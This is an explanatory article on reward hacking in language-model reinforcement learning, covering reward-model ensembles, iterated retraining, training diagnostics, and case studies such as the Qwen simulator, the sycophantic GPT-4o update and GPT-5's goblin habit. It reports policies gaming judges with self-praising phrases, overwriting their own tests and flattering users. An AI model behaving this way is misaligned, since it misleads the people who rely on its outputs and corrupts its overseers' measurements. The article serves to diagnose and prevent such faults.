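No way of combining scores helped with errors that all the members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such errors limit an ensemble. If each of *J* models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

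$$v = \sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho \right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can't bring it below 0.5σ². If the errors don't have very heavy tails, best-of-n sampling overrates its chosen response by at most √(2*v* log *n*) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Using five models lowers this limit by 23 percent, while going from 16 samples to 256 raises it by 41 percent. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because it shifts every score equally, so a penalty on disagreement has no effect on it.

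A developer might track the policy's score under a second reward model, as in Anthropic's split-data test, and stop training when that score starts to fall. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run as the one being optimized shared its errors, overrating the outputs it scored highest, so the score from such a model would probably fall too late. A second model with different pretraining is a better choice.

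### Retraining on fresh outputs

Another remedy, which Christiano and colleagues had already used for games and robots, is to retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If a run covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, each with a new reward model, the gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

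With α = 1 and β = 0.4, four stages would raise the gold score at *d* = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. The second stage would add about 1.2 and the fourth only 0.5. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances from each stage sum to the total distance. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They repeated most settings with eight seeds. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round and ground-truth scores rose, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third. A little overoptimization remained in every setting after the fourth round.

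Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Part of that advantage may come from having more data. Each round supplied comparisons for only 1,000 prompts, fewer than the 2,000 comparisons Gao's reward models needed to do much better than chance. By the last round, the pooled dataset had four times as many as a single round.

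The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the original supervised model was reliable but threw away the previous round's progress. Policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. According to Wolf and colleagues, one danger of continuing directly from the latest policy is that its outputs may have become so similar that even a better reward model has few distinct outputs to compare.

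## Finding reward faults during training and after release

A training curve can look healthy while the outputs get worse, so to find a faulty reward source, developers need to track at least one measurement that isn't used in training and check it often enough to act on the results.

### What to log

The most useful measurement is an independent score on a sample of the policy's current outputs. The score can come from an answer key for mathematics, or from people or a grader with different pretraining for open-ended tasks. Huang and colleagues used such a score to discover that their verifier had been hacked.

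Evaluations with few samples can give misleading results. If half of a policy's answers are correct, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 8 percentage points with 36 answers and 2 points with 500. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. In another of his runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

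Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty verifiers and propose a list of things to report. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. Besides the independent score, a basic log would contain:

- the mean reward, with each component plotted separately
- the spread of rewards within each group, and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal
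- the KL divergence from the starting model
- the average length of outputs, and how many hit the length limit
- the diversity of outputs, such as the share that begin with the same words

For tasks with right answers, another useful check on diversity is *pass@k*, the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in *k* attempts. Average accuracy can hide a loss of diversity. In one set of results that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models trained on self-generated rewards lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and gained it for only 0.7 percent, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

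Many developers also watch entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating it as a sign that training is going well. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training on random rewards with clipping mainly changes entropy, so entropy can change a lot even when the model is learning nothing from its reward.

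KL divergence is also a poor alarm for small habits. Suppose the starting model uses a pet phrase in 0.1 percent of its responses, and training raises this to 5 percent. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is

$$0.05 \log \frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95 \log \frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.15$$

Even putting the phrase in every response requires a KL divergence of only 6.9, less than the 8 that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one set of runs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a policy can also adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on the total KL penalty. Tracking length or formatting catches faults that developers already know about, but there are always other features a policy can exploit.

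One method the survey describes, Evaluator Stress Tests, examines the reward source instead. During training, a program takes some of the policy's outputs, either changes only their formatting or damages their meaning, and has the evaluator score them again. If the scores change a lot with formatting but little with meaning, recent gains probably come from exploiting the evaluator.

### What the patterns suggest

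The table lists common patterns and a sensible first response to each. Several of the checks come from Verma's list of symptoms, which he compiled from his own runs on one or a few GPUs.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | First check | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is zero from the start | The checker can't find the answers, or the policy never succeeds | Run the checker on answers known to be right | Fix the answer extraction, then try easier prompts or partial credit |
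| Reward rises and the independent score falls | Overoptimization or a specific exploit | Read the highest-scoring outputs and plot each reward component | Return to the best checkpoint and repair the reward source |
| Reward jumps within a few steps | The policy has found an exploit | Compare outputs from before and after the jump | Block the exploit and restart from before the jump |
| Reward is flat and most groups have equal scores | Prompts are too easy or too hard, or the reward has saturated | See whether the equal scores are high or low | Change the prompts or use a finer score |
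| Reward is flat although scores vary within groups | The grader is noisy, or the updates are too small | Score the same outputs twice | Narrow the criteria or average several gradings |
| Length rises with the reward | Longer reasoning helps, or the reward favours length | See whether the independent score rises too | Penalize length only if it doesn't |
| Outputs become alike | The policy has settled on one high-scoring form, or the training prompts overlap | Count repeated openings and look for text shared between prompts | Remove the overlap and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
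| KL divergence jumps and all scores fall | The updates are too large | Check gradient sizes and clipping | Lower the learning rate |

A gap between the training reward and the independent score is more worrying when it grows. A constant gap usually means that the reward source is badly calibrated, while a growing one suggests that the policy is moving toward outputs that the source overrates. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the errors did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

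Policies can begin exploiting reward faults within a few hundred training steps. Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, trained policies on mathematics against a judge that answered yes or no. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, which the policies had settled on within about 170 steps. In another experiment, the judges had eight planted biases. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Evaluating every 25 or 50 steps would have caught most of these exploits early, whereas evaluating only the final model would have revealed them after the run had been wasted.

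The results from Li and colleagues also show that one clean run is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. If a judge causes collapse in half of all runs, there is still a one-in-eight chance that three runs in a row will all look fine. Hacking can also disappear and return. When a policy can overwrite its own tests, its first attempts at hacking may fail and become rarer, then succeed later in training, especially if honest rewards are scarce.

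Language models can help search for exploits, but they miss many. On artificial hacks by coding agents, showing a detector ten attempts at once raised its macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.63. For a category of semantic hacks, the macro-F1 stayed between 0 and 0.4. People still have to read the outputs, starting with those that received the highest reward.

### A collapse that the reward did not cause

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes several failures from one project. The team trained a language model to simulate the software that an AI agent uses. Given the agent's actions so far, the model predicts what a terminal, web page or phone would show next. A judge model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

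The training data consisted of recorded sessions averaging about 13 turns. Any turn can serve as a training example, with all the earlier turns as its prompt. But when the researchers used several turns from the same session, the examples shared a long opening, and training quickly collapsed. The researchers relate this to the "Echo Trap", a failure in multi-turn agent training in which the reward variance collapses and the policy degenerates.

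The researchers fixed the problem by taking just one turn from each session, without replacing the judge. A developer who saw only the falling reward might have spent weeks improving the judge. Searching the training prompts for shared text takes minutes, so it makes sense to do this first. Taking one turn per session discards most of the possible examples, but the team still had about 92,000 sessions.

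### Self-praise and a rule-based anchor

The judge also had a weakness, and the policy learned to raise its score by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions did not make the simulation more faithful.

The Qwen Team responded by using a parser to extract the final prediction, so that the judge never saw the policy's reasoning. It also instructed the judge to require an exact match for content with only one correct value, where praise would not raise the score. For some examples, it added a rule-based check that returned 0 or 25 and combined the result with the judge's score, which ranged from 5 to 25. The judge's score had nine times the weight of the check.

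The team calls the rule an "objective anchor", but it makes up only a tenth of the reward. If the ratio describes the weights in a sum, failing the rule lowers the reward by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average rating by one point on its five-point scale adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Any phrase that raised the average by more than about 0.56 would therefore increase the total reward even if it made the response fail the check, and many examples had no check. The exact-match instruction and the parser may have helped more than the rule, but the team's account of the fixes doesn't give separate results for each.

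Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested a stronger kind of anchor. Egashira's team trained policies against a check that accepted any answer containing a certain trigger, and replaced it with a perfect check at regular intervals. Where training would otherwise have plateaued, using the perfect check every ten steps was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect check every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

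Fine-tuning the judge to reject known exploits also helps, but it doesn't protect against all new ones. When Li and colleagues did this, it prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen across two datasets. A new search then found other short phrases that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

The Qwen Team also tried two other rewards for the simulator, and neither worked well. In one, a judge saw the real output and chose whether the current policy or its starting version had predicted it more closely. This reward could only be 0 or 1, and the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible, so training converged slowly. In the other, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real system. Training barely converged because the judge rejected too many good predictions. A judge has no basis for telling a perfect prediction from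 the real output, so this reward became less reliable as predictions got closer to the real output.

The five separate ratings converged steadily and were also useful for monitoring, since they improved at very different rates. Factuality improved the most, by 11.3 percent, but remained the lowest of the five throughout, which an average would not have shown.

### Two quality rewards that failed in opposite ways

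A reward can also fail because it is too easy or too hard to raise. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained small language models to rewrite low-quality web pages into usable pretraining data, and tried three measures of quality as the reward.

The first reward was the score from fastText, a fast classifier that scores text by its short word sequences and was the best available tool for selecting good web pages. This reward quickly saturated at a high value because the policy had learned to write in an academic tone that the classifier scored highly. The second reward estimated how much each rewritten page would help a particular model learn. It stayed low and then dropped to zero, the value for leaving the text unchanged. The researchers think this signal was too fine-grained for the policy to find changes that reliably raised the reward.

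The policy did not learn to rewrite well from either reward, although on a dashboard the saturated one would have looked like a success and the one at zero like a failure.

The third measure, DataMan, is a language model that grades text on 13 criteria and gives an overall score. Yu and Xiong used the improvement in this score as their main reward, for quality, and added three smaller rewards for preserving the original text's meaning, structure and length. With all four, the quality, meaning and structure rewards rose together while the length reward stayed high. Without the three smaller rewards, the quality reward rose quickly to a high value while the other three measures dropped sharply.

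The researchers then pretrained 400-million-parameter models on the rewritten pages and tested them on 22 tasks. A model trained only on good original pages scored 0.190. Adding pages from the full system raised the score to 0.217, but adding pages from the version without faithfulness rewards raised it only to 0.195. Omitting the faithfulness rewards therefore eliminated more than four-fifths of the gain, even though the quality reward had looked excellent.

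fastText was still useful as an independent check. Pages from the full system also scored much higher on fastText, which had played no part in training the policy, so the improvement was not just an exploit specific to DataMan. This works only as long as nobody trains against the check. It also can't rule out faults that both measures share, which is why the pretraining results are the stronger evidence.

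### Gains from random rewards

A rise in the independent score shows that the policy improved, but the reward may not be the reason. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from the AIME 2025 competition.

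Random rewards don't favour any output, so their effects should cancel out on average. One explanation is that clipping upsets this balance. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't limit its increase. Training may then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which suits these problems.

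A second explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid this problem, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated multi-step arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these problems, while rewarding wrong answers made it collapse. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format.

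A third group of researchers argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also improve. The experiments are hard to compare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that one group cut off outputs at 1,024 tokens and used a learning rate one-fifth of another group's. Some prompts also left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box, and Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to that omission.

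*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes an explanation for the effects of random rewards that doesn't depend on clipping alone. If a model can already produce useful behaviour in response to a prompt, some random updates will by chance make that behaviour more common. In the paper's experiments, two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on identical outputs and random rewards. Even meaningless strings of tokens had very different effects depending on whether they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

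Whichever explanation is right, a gain on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that a reward works. The problem affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies include a run with random rewards, a run that rewards only the format, models from more than one family, and benchmarks published after the model's training data ends.

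### A floor and a ceiling

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compares its new reward with random rewards as a lower limit and rewards based on the answer key as an upper limit. If the new reward does no better than random rewards, the policy has probably learned nothing from it. If it matches the answer key, it works as well as a nearly perfect check.

The reward comes from a large language model that reads a problem and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, average the results, and then correct the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They compared this with an ordinary judge that had the same underlying model, prompt and kind of correction. This judge uses the probabilities the model assigns to the letters of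 the two options.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each reward and kept all other settings the same. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Accuracy | Gain over no training | Share of the range from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random (floor) | 72.8% | 0.65 | 0% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 3.35 | 66% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 4.65 | 98% |
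| Answer key (ceiling) | 76.9% | 4.75 | 100% |

The gain from random rewards is well within the noise, while the calibrated judge beat the floor by 4.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.05 to 6.05. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the improvement, but weaker evidence that it is as good as the answer key. The interval for the difference between the judge and the answer key runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better, so the judge may have captured as little as 57 percent of the range between floor and ceiling, even if those two scores are exact. The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary judge could also be noise, since the researchers got 74.85 and 73.90 percent when they evaluated one checkpoint twice.

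In every run, the researchers also recorded whether each training answer matched the answer key, even when this did not affect the reward. This let them track the gap between reward and accuracy over 25,600 answers per run. The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's accuracy throughout the run. If the policy had learned to fool the judge, the reward would have risen above the accuracy.

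The floor and ceiling also help interpret ambiguous symptoms. Under the calibrated judge, average answer length grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, probably because the model learned to reason more thoroughly and not because the judge rewarded length. Answers reached a similar 1,049 tokens in the answer-key run, but only 863 in the random run.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17 percent were. The policy scored 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, a difference that could be noise. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers stayed at 9 to 10 percent during training, so the fault was poor calibration rather than the policy increasingly exploiting the judge. The researchers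 suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred hard answers but have not tested this.

These results come from one seed, one small Qwen model and one subject, and the researchers' own company built the calibrated judge. The judge is also about 15 times the size of the policy, so a stronger policy might find weaknesses that this one could not. MATH-500 is older than Qwen3, so the model may have seen the test in training, but accuracy stayed flat in the random-reward run, which makes this a less likely explanation for the gain.

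### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two faulty rewards affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI doesn't describe a training run that collapsed or stalled in either case, so smooth training doesn't prove that a reward is sound.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

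The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, but it did not blame them alone.

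Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one that nobody has changed. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the main reward alone, the honest answer leads by 0.4. If developers add the ratings with a weight of *w*, the flattering answer gains 0.5*w* on the honest one and overtakes it when *w* exceeds 0.8. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

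Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

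The trial with users was not an independent check on the new reward, which had just begun to include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it also uses these ratings in such trials, among other measures. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in a trial that measures approval. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh it against the numbers.

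OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and said it could block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour, even if those concerns rest on people's judgement and trials with users look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. A sycophancy test would catch this fault if it returned, but the next fault may be one nobody has thought to test for.

### Goblins in GPT-5

The second fault was harmless, and OpenAI traced it in more detail. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models have mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more often starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since GPT-5.1's launch,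 and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but nobody considered this alarming at the time.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found the words concentrated in conversations with the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. An internet trend would have affected all the settings more evenly.

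The instruction to be playful explained part of this, but not why goblins were becoming more common with each model. OpenAI's researchers therefore used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. They also checked how each reward had scored these outputs. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

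Comparing outputs for the same task is the right test, since only reward differences between those outputs affect training, but it doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward. An output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. To separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness, researchers could replace "goblin" with an ordinary word and score the output again, much as in an evaluator stress test.

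The reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of these mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. All the model's personalities use the same weights, so a habit learned in one can appear in the others.

The habit then spread further through supervised training, which often uses responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples. If some of those responses mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to write about goblins, and the next set of examples can contain even more of them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It also found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

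OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction discouraging these mentions, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights.
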